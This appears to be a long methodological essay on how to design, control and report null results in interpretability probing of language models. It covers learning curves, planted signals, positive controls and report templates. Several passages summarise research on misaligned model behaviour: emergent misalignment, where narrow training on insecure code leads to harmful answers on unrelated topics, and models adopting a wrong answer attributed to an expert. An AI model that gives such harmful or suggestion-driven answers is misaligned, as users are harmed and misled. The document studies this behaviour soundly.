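With 2,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, this probe would usually give a null result, and it would almost always pass an equivalence test against 0.60. The bound would be correct for that trained probe, but the claim that no linear probe reaches 0.60 would be false. Real activations are easier to learn from than this example because their variation tends to concentrate in fewer directions, but a weak signal in a large activation can easily need more training data than a typical study has.

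Formulas for the necessary training size are not much help when researchers expect no difference between probes. Zhu and colleagues take half of the difference between two probes' scores in a pilot study and use it to solve a theoretical bound for the number of training examples. In their case studies, the recommended sizes always gave at least 80% power, but the method only works if there is a difference to start from.

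The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it appears. It is based on a calculation that, for activations of 4,096 numbers, 40,000 examples keep a linear probe within 5 points of the best accuracy. That calculation counts 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, but 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each allow (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. With the correct count, the same bound requires about 73 million examples.

A learning curve is more practical. The researcher trains the probe on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, with several random draws at each size, retunes the regularisation each time, and tests every probe on the same held-out set. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the probe has not reached its limit and the study cannot support a claim of absence. A curve that stays flat near 0.5 is better evidence, but as the table shows, a faint signal can produce a curve that looks flat over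 a tenfold increase in data. Planting a signal of known strength in the activations would show whether a signal that strong would have raised the curve by then.

Zhang and Yao used a learning curve in this way when they tested models that predict how people rate the emotional effect of sounds. A model trained on one collection did worse on another, but ten labelled examples from the new collection closed 20% of the gap, 100 closed 64% and 200 closed 69%. When they tried to predict listeners' physical responses instead, every method fell far short of the best attainable score. They had no learning curve for that task, so they reported that every method they tried had failed and did not claim that the information was absent.

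## Positive controls: showing that the pipeline could have found the property

If a software fault replaces every activation with zeros, the AUC is exactly 0.5, both overall and in every bootstrap sample. The confidence interval therefore has zero width, and the study passes an equivalence test at any margin. Collecting more examples would not expose the fault.

In a positive control, the researcher takes a property that the activations certainly carry, runs it through the same pipeline and checks that the probe finds it. If the control fails, the null result for the target property (the one the study is about) is not evidence of absence. If it passes, the researcher can rule out any fault that would also have hidden the control property. Problems specific to the target remain possible, such as wrong labels or a much fainter signal.

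### Reading a known property from the same activations

An auditor who has probed for deception could use the same activations to predict the tense of each text's main verb. The auditor changes only the labels, keeping the same splits, layer search, probe family and number of examples. The auditor should set the passing score before running the control.

This control fails if the activations are all zeros or if the code has matched them to the wrong texts. But it can miss activations read from the wrong position. Subhnil and colleagues read some activations as many as 512 tokens too early. The topic of a text is often just as easy to read 512 tokens earlier, so a control based on topic would probably have passed. Predicting the token at the intended position would have been a better control.

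Zhang and Yao studied sound and emotion using brain recordings from 31 people listening to music, and they ran several controls, each to detect a different fault. To check the channel labels, they confirmed that a rhythm typical of the back of the head was stronger there than at the front in all 31 listeners. To check the timing, they averaged the recordings around each annotated blink and found the large signal that blinks produce. They also counted the event markers and looked for a response to the start of each sound.

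Zhang and Yao's main question was about individuals, so they added a control for each listener. Recordings drift during a session, so they should predict how far into the session a trial took place. This worked for 29 of the 31 listeners. Zhang and Yao then tested whether each listener's recordings predicted that listener's ratings of the music on eight scales. Of the 248 tests, 9 had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 12.4 expected by chance.

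They also tried making the pipeline more sensitive. Removing eye-movement artefacts raised the number of listeners who passed the individual control from 26 to 29, but the number of tests with p below 0.05 fell from 13 to 9.

Each listener had rated only about 30 excerpts, so the individual null results are weak evidence of absence even though the positive control passed. A simulation with that many trials detected a correlation of 0.40 between recordings and ratings only 13% of the time, and a larger rerun detected it 10% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 314 trials per person. The individual control passed because drift is a strong signal, with a correlation of 0.57 between predicted and actual trial order. Zhang and Yao warn that a null with positive controls "can still be a negative result about nothing at all", and they draw no conclusion from the individual tests.

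### Planting a signal of known strength

A control with a strong signal shows that the pipeline works, but not how weak a signal it could find. To measure that, researchers can plant signals of several strengths and plot how often the pipeline detects each one as a detection curve.

One way to do this is to change each activation *h*ᵢ to

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + ½ *s* σ *y*ᵢ *u*.

Here *u* is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the example's label. The strength *s* is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. The procedure has five steps:

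1. Give the texts random labels, in the same proportions as the real ones and with related examples kept together. Random labels prevent the planted signal from mixing with a real one.
2. Choose a direction *u* and a strength *s*, and change the activations.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline, including the layer search, the tuning of the probe and the significance test.
4. Repeat with new labels and directions, and record the share of runs that detect the signal.
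5. Do the same at every strength, including zero, which serves as a null control.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are for a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples and tested on 1,000, run 200 times at each strength. The middle column assumes independent noise of equal size in every direction.

| Planted strength *s* (invented) | AUC of the best possible probe | Runs that detected the signal (invented) |
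|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |
| 0.25 | 0.570 | 19 of 200 (9.5%) |
| 0.50 | 0.638 | 73 of 200 (36.5%) |
| 0.75 | 0.702 | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |
| 1.00 | 0.760 | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The detection rate reaches 80% at a strength of about 0.7, where the best possible AUC is about 0.69. A null result from this pipeline is therefore good evidence against a signal of that strength and form. At a strength of 0.5, the pipeline would miss the signal in almost two runs out of three. The power formula gives a minimum detectable AUC of 0.545 for 1,000 test examples, but that is the AUC of the probe as trained. The planted runs also show how much the probe loses from training on only 2,000 examples.

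Adding the signal to stored activations doesn't test the code that recorded them. Even if that code had recorded only zeros, the probe would find a planted signal of fixed size every time, because there would be no noise around it. Adding the signal while the model runs, at the layer and token under study, tests the recording code as well.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports planted controls that covered only part of a pipeline. Nadaf studies why training a language model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One theory predicts that the model's weights can move in certain "flat" directions with unusually little effect on its predictions. Nadaf moved the weights by five distances ε along directions linked to the harmful behaviour and measured the change in predictions, *L*. For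 small movements, *L* ≈ *c*ε^β, where β is 2 for an ordinary direction and higher for a flat one. The claim that a direction is not flat needs the same kind of support as a null probing result, even though the method is not a probe.

| Run | What it tested | Condition fixed in advance | Measured β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted curve with β = 2 | Curve fitting only | About 2 | 2.00 |
| Planted curve with β = 4 | Curve fitting only | Above 3 | 4.00 |
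| Random directions | Whole pipeline, on the model | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.002 |
| Directions linked to the behaviour | Whole pipeline, on the model | – | 2.001 |

The planted curves show that the fitting step can return a value as high as 4, so the result of 2.001 is not just its upper limit. The random directions show that the whole pipeline gives a sensible value for ordinary directions. But no control put a flat direction through the whole pipeline, and Nadaf acknowledges that the planted curves do not show that the method would have found one in the model. Running the same code on a small network built with a known flat direction would test this.

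A second experiment in the same study had a control that did run on the model. Nadaf tested whether removing one narrow direction would reduce misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character. As a control, Nadaf removed a broader direction that should reduce misalignment. The misalignment score fell by 0.409, compared with 0.122 for a random direction. Removing the narrow direction showed no selective effect on misalignment. In one appendix, Nadaf concludes from the passed control that the effect is really absent. The main text more carefully reports only a failure to find an effect, because the minimum detectable effect was larger than the preset equivalence margin.

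### Whether planted signals are too easy

A pipeline that finds a planted signal may still miss a real property. The planted signal lies along one direction and matches the labels perfectly, while a real property may vary from text to text or need a curved boundary.

The stated strength of a planted signal can also be misleading. Suppose an activation contains two numbers with independent noise. The standard deviation is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the planted direction lies halfway between the two axes. The standard deviation along that direction is about 7.1, so a strength of 0.5 standard deviations separates the classes by about 3.5 units, or 2.5 units on each number. For the second number, that is 25 standard deviations, so a linear probe will find this apparently weak signal every time. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random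 direction often overlaps partly with some that have little noise.

Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the planted signal's strength as the AUC that a probe reaches on it with ample training data. They can also plant the signal along a direction taken from a real property, such as the difference between the average activations for past-tense and present-tense sentences.

Although the objection limits what a detected signal shows, it makes a missed signal more informative, because a pipeline that cannot find an easy signal of a given strength will probably miss a harder one too. The detection curve therefore likely overestimates the pipeline's sensitivity to harder signals.

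Weakening a real property gives a more natural test. If a probe for tense has an AUC of *A* and the researcher flips a random share *e* of the tense labels, the AUC of the same probe becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5),

provided the two classes are equally common. Flipping 40% of the labels lowers a perfect score to 0.60. By flipping different shares in both the training and test data and rerunning the pipeline, the researcher gets a detection curve for a property that the model itself encodes. The property is still easy to read in each text, so this does not fully imitate a signal that is faint everywhere.

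Zhang and Yao measured detection with both artificial and real signals. For the artificial signals, they simulated data with the same correlations between measurements as their recordings and added associations of known strength. The figure of 314 trials per person comes from these simulations, and it rose to 4,888 for a correlation of 0.10. They call these figures lower bounds because the simulated data had no drift and fewer extreme values than real recordings.

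For the real signal, they varied the number of trials in the recordings of 75 people hearing tones. Reaching 80% detection took 57 trials with scalp recordings and 233 with heart rate. They also checked their method of predicting detection rates by estimating each person's response from half the trials and predicting detection in the other half. The predictions were within 0.03 of the observed rates on average.

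### Matching the control to the property

A control is more informative if it is about as hard to detect as the target. If an AUC of 0.60 would matter for the target, a control with an AUC of 0.99 shows little about whether the pipeline could have detected a signal that weak. Flipping some of the control's labels can bring its AUC down to 0.60.

The control should also have the same number of classes as the target. With 1,000 training examples, a two-class control has 500 per class, while a ten-class target has only 100. For the same reason, the control for a rare property should be equally rare. If only 20 of 1,000 test examples are positive for the target, the control should also have 20 positives, which the researcher can arrange by discarding examples.

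The control signal should also be about as rare as the target might be. If the target may appear in only one text in twenty, the researcher should plant the control signal in one text in twenty, because a signal present in every text would be too easy to detect.

Even a control that matches in all these respects may not show that the pipeline could have found the target property if the two properties take different forms. *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013), a doctoral thesis by Julien Dubois, provides an example from neuroscience. It describes several null results from brain scans. In one, scans showed no significant evidence of representations of familiar people, even in regions where electrodes had found neurons that responded to familiar people in other subjects. These failures led Dubois to test the method in macaques, whose brains have well-studied patches that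 respond to faces.

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) published the results of that test in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*. As Neuroskeptic explains in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the monkeys saw pictures of five men, each from five viewpoints. The researchers scanned five monkeys and recorded from individual neurons in four, with one monkey in both groups. They then tried to decode the viewpoint and the man's identity from each kind of data.

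The scans revealed the face's viewpoint in every face patch but not its identity. Neurons in the patches nearer the front of the brain carried strong information about identity. The contrast was greatest in patch AL, where neurons encoded both properties.

Viewpoint would have seemed an ideal positive control for identity, because both properties had five classes and the pictures and scans were the same. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the difference lay in how the neurons were arranged. Neurons that prefer the same viewpoint tend to sit together, while those that prefer the same identity are more scattered. A scanner measures blood flow in small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons. If half of the neurons in one volume respond to one man and half to another, the total activity is the same for both faces, and the scan shows no difference between them. This explanation rests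 on an analysis of how the two kinds of neurons cluster, because the researchers could not rearrange the neurons to test it directly.

A probe takes each number in an activation as a separate input, so it does not have this problem, but averaging activations over tokens can cause a similar one. If a property pushes the activation one way at some tokens and the opposite way at others, the average may contain no trace of it. The language of the text affects most tokens in a similar way, so a positive control that tests for language would still pass.

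Researchers can also plant a signal that imitates the exclusive-or case from Othello. They can choose two directions, push each activation forwards or backwards along each one at random, and label the activation by whether the two pushes had the same sign. A linear probe should miss this signal at any strength, but the detection curve of a one-hidden-layer network shows whether the study had enough data for that network to find it.

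### Checking that the model can do the task

If a model's answers depend on a property, its activations must carry information about that property somewhere. Li and colleagues' Othello network almost never chose an illegal move, and a move's legality depends on the colours of the discs. This was a good reason to suspect that the linear colour probes had missed something.

To run this check, the researcher asks the model about the property on the same texts that the probe uses. The model's answers need to beat the text-only floor, because otherwise it may only be responding to telltale words. If the probe reads the last token of the question, the model should also have to answer immediately, because it might identify a prime number after a page of reasoning without representing the answer at that token.

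A model's poor answers do not show that its activations lack the information. In Ferrara's experiments, linear probes detected alterations to activations that the models could not report. A null result from a probe is less surprising when the model cannot do the task, but we cannot infer from the model's failure whether the pipeline works.

The same check matters when a language model is part of the measurement tool. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt to audit a tool that uses a language model to track how solutions to maths problems move between interpretations of the problem. As a positive control, the researchers joined two independent solutions to the same problem, which the tool should detect as a fresh start. The tool's original model did not fit on their hardware, so they used a smaller 7-billion-parameter model.

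The smaller model recorded only 19 new interpretations across 120 solutions and never marked a return to an earlier one. The positive control had an AUC of 0.39. Scrambled and spliced solutions scored between 0.52 and 0.59. On their own, these scores might have suggested that the tool could not recognise incoherent reasoning, but because the control had failed, the paper reports the audit as inconclusive and attributes the result to the smaller model.

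### When the control itself goes wrong

A positive control can also fail because it does not have the effect the researcher expected. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a case of this in its main experiments, which used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers linked each feature to the next token that was most overrepresented, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active. They then removed the feature's contribution from the activations and tested whether this hurt predictions of that token more than other predictions.

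Only 45% of the 405 features passed. The others might have lacked the expected effect, or the test might have been too insensitive to detect it. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers computed the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the model's score for the token. Removing this direction should have hurt predictions of the token, so it served as the positive control. In the table, "wrong sign" means that the removal hurt predictions of the token less than it hurt other predictions.

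| Model and layer | Features that passed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

At layer 8 of the larger model, the test detected only 7% of the positive controls, although 42% of the real features passed it. The control was faulty because removing its direction usually had the opposite of the intended effect, so the 7% doesn't measure the test's sensitivity. The effect may have reversed because the direction was chosen for the effect of a small change, and removing it can be a large change.

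The paper relies on the control only where the wrong-sign rate was below 10%, which leaves the two layers of the smaller model. In those layers, the test detected 90% of the controls but supported only 40% of the features. Low sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, unless the features' effects were much weaker than the controls'. The 90% is probably too high, because the paper used the same score to decide whether a control was valid and whether the test had detected it. Keeping only the layers where the controls scored well raises the detection rate. Checking validity separately, for example by confirming on other texts that the removal lowers the token's score, would avoid this.

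Zhang and Yao had a control that failed because of its pass criterion, and following that criterion would have meant discarding a valid dataset. They first looked for the brain's response to sound within 300 milliseconds, but in these recordings it peaked at 452. They also compared the response with later periods in which the recordings were noisier. When they instead tested the whole period after the sound began, the response was clear.

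Changing a criterion after a failure is risky, because almost any control will pass after enough revisions. Zhang and Yao had specific reasons for the change and disclosed it. The new test also found no significant response before the sound began, as it should if it was detecting a real reaction. In skin recordings from 94 people, nobody passed both of the controls chosen in advance, and they withdrew that analysis instead of changing the criteria or reporting a null result.

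## Writing and reviewing the report

*Before the Choice* (Sion Israel Sion, November 2026) is useful for learning to report null results because Sion got three and had to describe each differently.

Sion asked whether a language model that chooses between two paths holds information about the path it rejects. Each prompt describes a small world of arbitrarily named states. Actions A and B each start a path that runs from state to state and ends in a reward, and the model answers with the better action. Sion recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, then tested whether a probe could identify the second state on the rejected path from six candidates.

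The two worlds in each pair had the same best action but different rejected paths. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right in both worlds. Guessing independently in each world would get 1 pair in 36 right, a paired accuracy of 0.028.

### The plan and the sealed test

Sion preregistered the test, fixing and recording the plan before seeing the results. Probing could start only after a model had chosen the better action in at least 70% of the simpler worlds. Qwen3-4B did so in 9 out of 16, so Sion dropped it and eventually settled on Gemma-4-31B-it, which did so in 60 out of 60.

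Sion also changed the target before recording any activations. The original target was the last state on the rejected path, but in all 300 pilot worlds this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it from the rewards without following any path.

The search covered 17 depths in the network, two probe sizes, four regularisation penalties and three random seeds, which makes 408 training runs. Each run stopped after five passes through the data without improvement, or after 60 passes in total. The whole search was limited to 48 hours of processor time, and Sion could not choose settings from an unfinished search. The settings with the best average score on 77 validation pairs would go on to the test.

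Sion would open the test data once. The verdict would be "insufficient" if there were fewer than 180 usable pairs or fewer than 100 families (groups of related worlds). To succeed, the probe had to beat four comparison scores, with the 95% interval for each lead above zero.

On the validation pairs, the best settings reached 0.030, while a classifier that used text features and the model's choice reached 0.156. Sion kept to the plan anyway. The sealed test had 293 pairs from 200 families, and the probe's paired accuracy was 0.020 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.038).

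| Comparison | Paired accuracy | Probe's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe given the average embedding of the prompt's tokens | 0.000 | 0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) |
| Probe trained on shuffled targets, best of three | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) |
| Identify four other states, then choose between the two left | about 0.020 | 0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) |
| Classifier given text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |

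The probe beat only the first comparison, so the preregistered hypothesis failed.

### Enough samples but not enough sensitivity

The sample was larger than the plan required, and the interval excluded any paired accuracy above about 0.04. The result would easily have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10. But this precision didn't help interpret the result, because the probe also failed at much simpler tasks.

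The probe scored each candidate by comparing the activation with a fixed vector for the candidate's name, the average of the model's input embeddings for the name's tokens. The test worlds used new names, so the probe had to learn a matching rule that would work for any name. After the test, Sion checked whether this kind of probe could identify states that the prompt prints beside the chosen action. It scored close to chance on development data. Linear probes on the same activations decoded the model's choice with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, so the recording had worked and the problem was in matching activations to names.

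More test pairs would only have narrowed the interval around the same uninformative score. The plan ensured precision by requiring at least 180 pairs, but it didn't require evidence that the probe could read any state. Results during development had been a warning, because probes for four other states scored 0.80 to 0.93 on their training data but only 0.24 to 0.31 on new families, where guessing gives 0.167. If the plan had required a positive control to pass first, the test data would have stayed sealed for a better probe.

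Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with the model's own activations at the points where it reads each name. The probe's paired accuracy for the rejected state rose to 0.688, but a control that identified the chosen state and then picked the other one scored 0.818. The control could do this because each world had only two states at the second step, one on each path. Success on this task therefore would not have shown that the activation carried separate information about the rejected path. Sion had already written a plan for a second sealed test and suspended it.

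### The redesigned experiment

In the new worlds, each path forks after its first state, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two worlds in a pair have these outcomes swapped on the rejected path. In the main condition, the swapped rules come late in the prompt, after the model has read both names. The activations for the names are therefore identical in both worlds, which Sion verified bit by bit in 1,000 pairs. A probe that relied only on the names and the chosen action would produce the same output in both worlds and be right in at most one, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.50. A higher score would require information from the activation just before the answer.

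Sion first planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right in both worlds and compare the result with 25%, which is the chance rate only if the two answers are independent. A probe that has no information about the correct answers but always gives opposite answers in the two worlds is right in both for half of the pairs. In a simulation of such a probe, the planned test reported a false detection every time. Before recording the new data, Sion switched to measuring accuracy in single worlds and comparing it with 50%.

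The first run used 2,000 worlds, and the probe's accuracy was 0.479 (p = 0.75). This time there was a positive control, which tested whether the probe could identify which of twelve candidates was the first state on the chosen path. The control result was 0.399, below the required 0.80, so Sion called the null result inconclusive.

Part of the problem was that Sion had chosen layer 56 using scores for the rejected path that were all close to chance, so the choice was mostly noise. At layer 40, the control reached 0.752. Its score was also rising with the amount of training data, from 0.394 with about 218 worlds to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852.

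Sion added 3,000 worlds and chose the layer using the control rather than the target. The split was 700 families for training, 100 for choosing the layer and 200 for the final evaluation. The control passed at 0.886 (0.855 to 0.915). A second control, predicting which continuation of the chosen path led to the reward, scored 0.756. Accuracy for the rejected path was 0.521 (0.480 to 0.557; p = 0.18), based on 141 families.

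### What an accuracy of 0.521 rules out

To interpret the interval, suppose the probe reads the right continuation in a fraction *q* of the worlds and performs at chance in the rest. Its accuracy is then *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, or 0.5 + *q*/2.

| True accuracy | Share of worlds the probe reads, *q* | Inside the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.52 | 4% | Yes |
| 0.55 | 10% | Yes |
| 0.60 | 20% | No |
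| 0.756 (the score for the chosen path) | 51% | No |

The result therefore rules out a signal that this probe could read as easily as the one for the chosen path, but not a signal that it could read in only one world out of ten.

Whether that matters depends on the smallest effect of interest, which Sion did not set for this comparison. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.02, so the upper end of a 90% interval would be about 0.55. An equivalence test would pass with a limit of 0.56 and fail with a limit of 0.54, so anyone who set the limit now, after seeing the interval, could determine the result.

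The study is open to other criticisms:

- The final result is exploratory, as Sion acknowledges, because there was no new sealed test.
- The controls were strong signals, so they do not measure the probe's sensitivity to faint ones.
- The second control was easier than the target. It included worlds in which the activations for the names could differ within a pair, so the names themselves may have helped. Sion found only 26 families in which they were identical for the chosen path. Accuracy there was 0.712, with an interval of 0.596 to 0.827, but Sion selected these families after seeing the data.
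- Layer 40 was the best layer for the control, and the rejected path may be easier to read elsewhere. Sion also tested only one token position and one kind of probe in this condition.
- The analysis left out the worlds in which the model chose the wrong action, which were roughly 27% of the total.

The result also depends on the order of the prompt. When the swapped rules came before the names, the same kind of probe reached 0.703 (0.648 to 0.758), while the best control Sion tried on those pairs reached 0.517. These comparisons were also exploratory, but they are a good reason not to write that the model lacks information about paths it rejects.

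### A report form

A reader should be able to find all of this without reconstructing the project's history. The form below has eight entries, filled in for Sion's final result. Researchers should complete the entries for the claim, the search, the comparison, the smallest effect of interest and the pass marks for the controls before they see any test scores.

| Entry | *Before the Choice*, final result |
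|---|---|
| Claim | The probe did not detect which continuation of the rejected path led to the reward. This is a claim about one probe family, not about whether the information is gone or unused. |
| Search | Gemma-4-31B-it; last prompt token; layer 40, chosen by the control's score on 100 separate families; low-rank probe that matches activations to names; 700 training families. Earlier failures: 408 training runs for the sealed test, and a run at layer 56. |
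| Comparison | 0.50, the most that a probe could reach from the names and the chosen action alone |
| Sample and interval | 141 families; accuracy 0.521, 95% interval 0.480 to 0.557; only worlds in which the model chose correctly |
| Smallest effect of interest | None set in advance |
| Controls | First state on the chosen path: failed at 0.399, later passed at 0.886 (pass mark 0.80). Continuation of the chosen path: 0.756. No control with a faint signal. |
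| Deviations | Chance level corrected from 0.25 to 0.50 before recording; new layer and more data after the control failed; no new sealed test |
| Data and code | World generator, code, probe weights and decision records are public. The archive lists the large activation files by checksum but does not contain them. |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar checklist for interpretability claims of every kind. It covers the exact quantity measured, the kind of evidence the method provides, the kind the claim needs, the alternatives still open, the robustness checks and the scope, but not sample size or sensitivity. When a finding is positive, the method has evidently detected something, so a measure of sensitivity is often unnecessary, but a null result needs one.

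Some entries will be embarrassing to fill in, but it is best to fill them in anyway. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into code, gives a good example of how to report a missing positive control: "None was registered and none was run." It adds that ruling out two specific faults does not show that the method was sensitive enough.

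*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tested whether extra context in the prompt changes how accurately models transcribe recorded interviews. This paper, too, is open about working without a preset smallest effect of interest, and it discloses that its reading of the interval as a practical bound was post hoc. When the analysis allowed for related recordings, the interval stayed narrow for one model (−0.1 to 1.0) but widened for the other (−25.5 to 14.6), and the paper describes the wider interval as essentially uninformative.

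Reporting deviations from the plan takes the most discipline, because authors often leave them out. Willroth and Atherton (2024) cite a review of 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. It found that 93% had departed from their plans, and that 36% of those reported none of their deviations. Willroth and Atherton propose a table with one row per deviation, plus a section for decisions that the plan had left open.

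They also asked journal editors how deviations affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average was 3.3 when authors disclosed and explained the deviation, and 1.3 when it emerged during peer review. The analysis included only 34 of the 170 editors they contacted, and those who answered may care more than most about preregistration. Even so, the large difference suggests that disclosing a deviation does authors little harm.

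A failed control belongs in the table even when the criterion for passing was badly specified. In the study of whether models can report changes to their own activations, Ferrara badly specified the criterion for a shuffled-label control. Ferrara reports that the control failed under this criterion, explains the mistake, and gives the appropriate test, in which none of the 200 shuffled runs for either model matched the real probe.

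### Three verdicts

The entries in the form lead to one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | A positive control failed or is missing, nobody set a smallest effect of interest, or the interval includes effects of that size. | "This test could not determine whether X is decodable here." |
| Bounded null | A control about as faint as the smallest effect of interest passed, and the upper limit is below that effect for every layer, position and probe family in the claim. | "On these texts, our trained linear probes at layers 1 to 32 have AUCs below 0.60 for X." |
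| Evidence of absence across several methods | Several methods with different weaknesses each gave a bounded null, and they did not all rely on the same labels, texts and code. | "Four methods found no sign of X above the stated bounds, so X is probably absent in the forms they can detect." |

All three of Sion's null results are inconclusive by this standard. The sealed test used a probe that could not identify names. The control failed in the first run of the new design. The last result comes much closer to a bounded null, but it lacks a margin and a faint control. Its interval is still worth reporting, because the next researcher can use it to decide what size of effect to plan for.

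A null result from one study can also be informative in some conditions and inconclusive in others. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether certain changes help AI agents pool what they know in a market. One change, prompting the agents to act strategically, had no significant effect. In the hardest markets, the typical error was 0.69 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.36, so the paper treats the null as informative. In easier markets, the figures were 0.28 and 0.38, so even a change that removed all of the error would probably have gone undetected. The paper makes no claim about those markets.

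### Rewriting two overstated sentences

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends stating the detection limit in the sentence that reports the null, because "a null without an MDE [minimum detectable effect] has no teeth." Its example compares two directions in a model's activations, one linked to refusing a request and the other to judging it morally. Their similarity was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that position, random directions exceeded 0.41 in 5% of cases.

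Reblitz-Richardson would avoid the word "dissociation" and write that there is "no coupling detectable above" 0.10, against a random level of 0.41. This is clearly better, but a reader could mistake 0.10 for the detection limit. The limit is 0.41, because a similarity of 0.30 would also have looked like chance. It would be clearer to write that the measured similarity was 0.10 and that the test could not have detected a link weaker than 0.41.

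The same approach works for probes. An overstated summary of Sion's final result might read:

> Gemma does not represent the paths it rejects.

A supported version is longer:

> In Gemma-4-31B-it, our probe at layer 40 did not detect which continuation of the rejected path led to the reward (accuracy 0.521, 95% interval 0.480 to 0.557, 141 families). It did detect the continuation of the chosen path (0.756). The interval does not exclude accuracies up to about 0.56. With the rules in a different order, accuracy was 0.703.

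The second example is the auditor who tested 100 balanced examples and got an AUC of 0.52. Suppose the audit report reads:

> The probe found no significant sign of the trait (p = 0.37), so the model is free of it.

If the auditor ran no positive control, the report should say:

> Our linear probe had an AUC of 0.52 for the trait on 100 balanced examples (90% interval 0.425 to 0.615). The interval includes 0.60, the weakest signal we had decided would matter, and we did not run a positive control. The test is inconclusive, and we do not claim that the trait is absent.

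The verbs in a probing report matter as well as the numbers. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half used language that could suggest stronger evidence than the method provided. Papers commonly trained a probe and then wrote that the model "encodes" a property. Language models did most of the audit's classification, and when seven models repeated it, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%, so "about half" is a rough figure.

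The paper itself uses "encodes" inconsistently. Its coding rules put the word among the strongest claims, which are about mechanisms, but its checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about mere association. "Does not encode" is just as ambiguous, and writing "our linear probes did not predict X" avoids the problem.

### Reviewing a null result

A reviewer should check the positive control first, because sample size hardly matters if the control failed or is missing. Reblitz-Richardson gives an example in which the control scored below chance level. The test measured how much of a direction lay within a set of moral directions. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 from random directions. A low score for any other direction at that token therefore could not be evidence of absence.

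Next, the reviewer can compare the claim in the form with the title, abstract and conclusion. Overstatement also occurs outside abstracts. In the audit by Joshi and colleagues, about 53% of claims overreached both in the abstracts and in the rest of the papers. The reviewer should also check that the search entry includes the abandoned attempts and that the margin and pass marks predate the results.

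It helps if the reviewer has not worked on the study. Reblitz-Richardson published a finding that a measure of fragility was 7 to 15 times higher in a model's late layers than in its early ones. Much of the difference came from the larger scale of late activations, and correcting for this reduced the ratio to about 2. Nobody noticed the error during repeated working sessions, and someone found it on a fresh reading after publication.

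Some venues have their own criteria for negative results. NeurIPS's *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) put them in a separate category, where a submission must offer deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment did not turn out as hoped, address an important question, and contradict a popular belief. Sion's sealed test would probably not meet the first requirement on its own, but the later work on why the probe failed might.

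The first two requirements are reasonable tests of a paper's value. The third has nothing to do with whether the negative claim is true, so reviewers judging the evidence should ignore it.

### Can anyone establish absence?

Researchers could object that nobody can meet these demands, because there is always another layer, probe family or fainter control to try. No result could then count against the claim that a model represents something.

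In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) comes close to accepting this. The study gave models questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then examined whether the models draw on the expert's supposed opinion when they later explain their answers.

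Three methods gave promising results in these models, but none passed its own control. In one model, changing the activations along a direction that tracked the expert's answer had a large effect, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the link is "not established", and argues that a negative result never supports more than this. When several methods fail, it shows that the promising results were poor evidence, not that the link is absent.

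That conclusion is right for this study, because the controls tested whether the positive results were specific to the expert's answer. They did not show that the methods would have detected a real link of a given size. But the conclusion is too strict as a general rule, because it treats sensitive and insensitive tests alike. Sion takes the better view that a null from a sensitive, well-powered test has to count against a specific hypothesis, since otherwise no experiment could refute it.

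Sion could also have tested for a bounded null. Sion considered a new sealed test with about 600 families but decided against it, because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as a true accuracy of 0.52. The same number of families would have been enough to test whether accuracy was below 0.55. The standard error would be about 0.012, so the test would pass almost every time if the true accuracy were 0.50, and about 80% of the time if it were 0.52. Sion would still have needed a faint control, but the computing cost would have been small, since recording the 4,800 worlds of the first sealed test cost $0.75.

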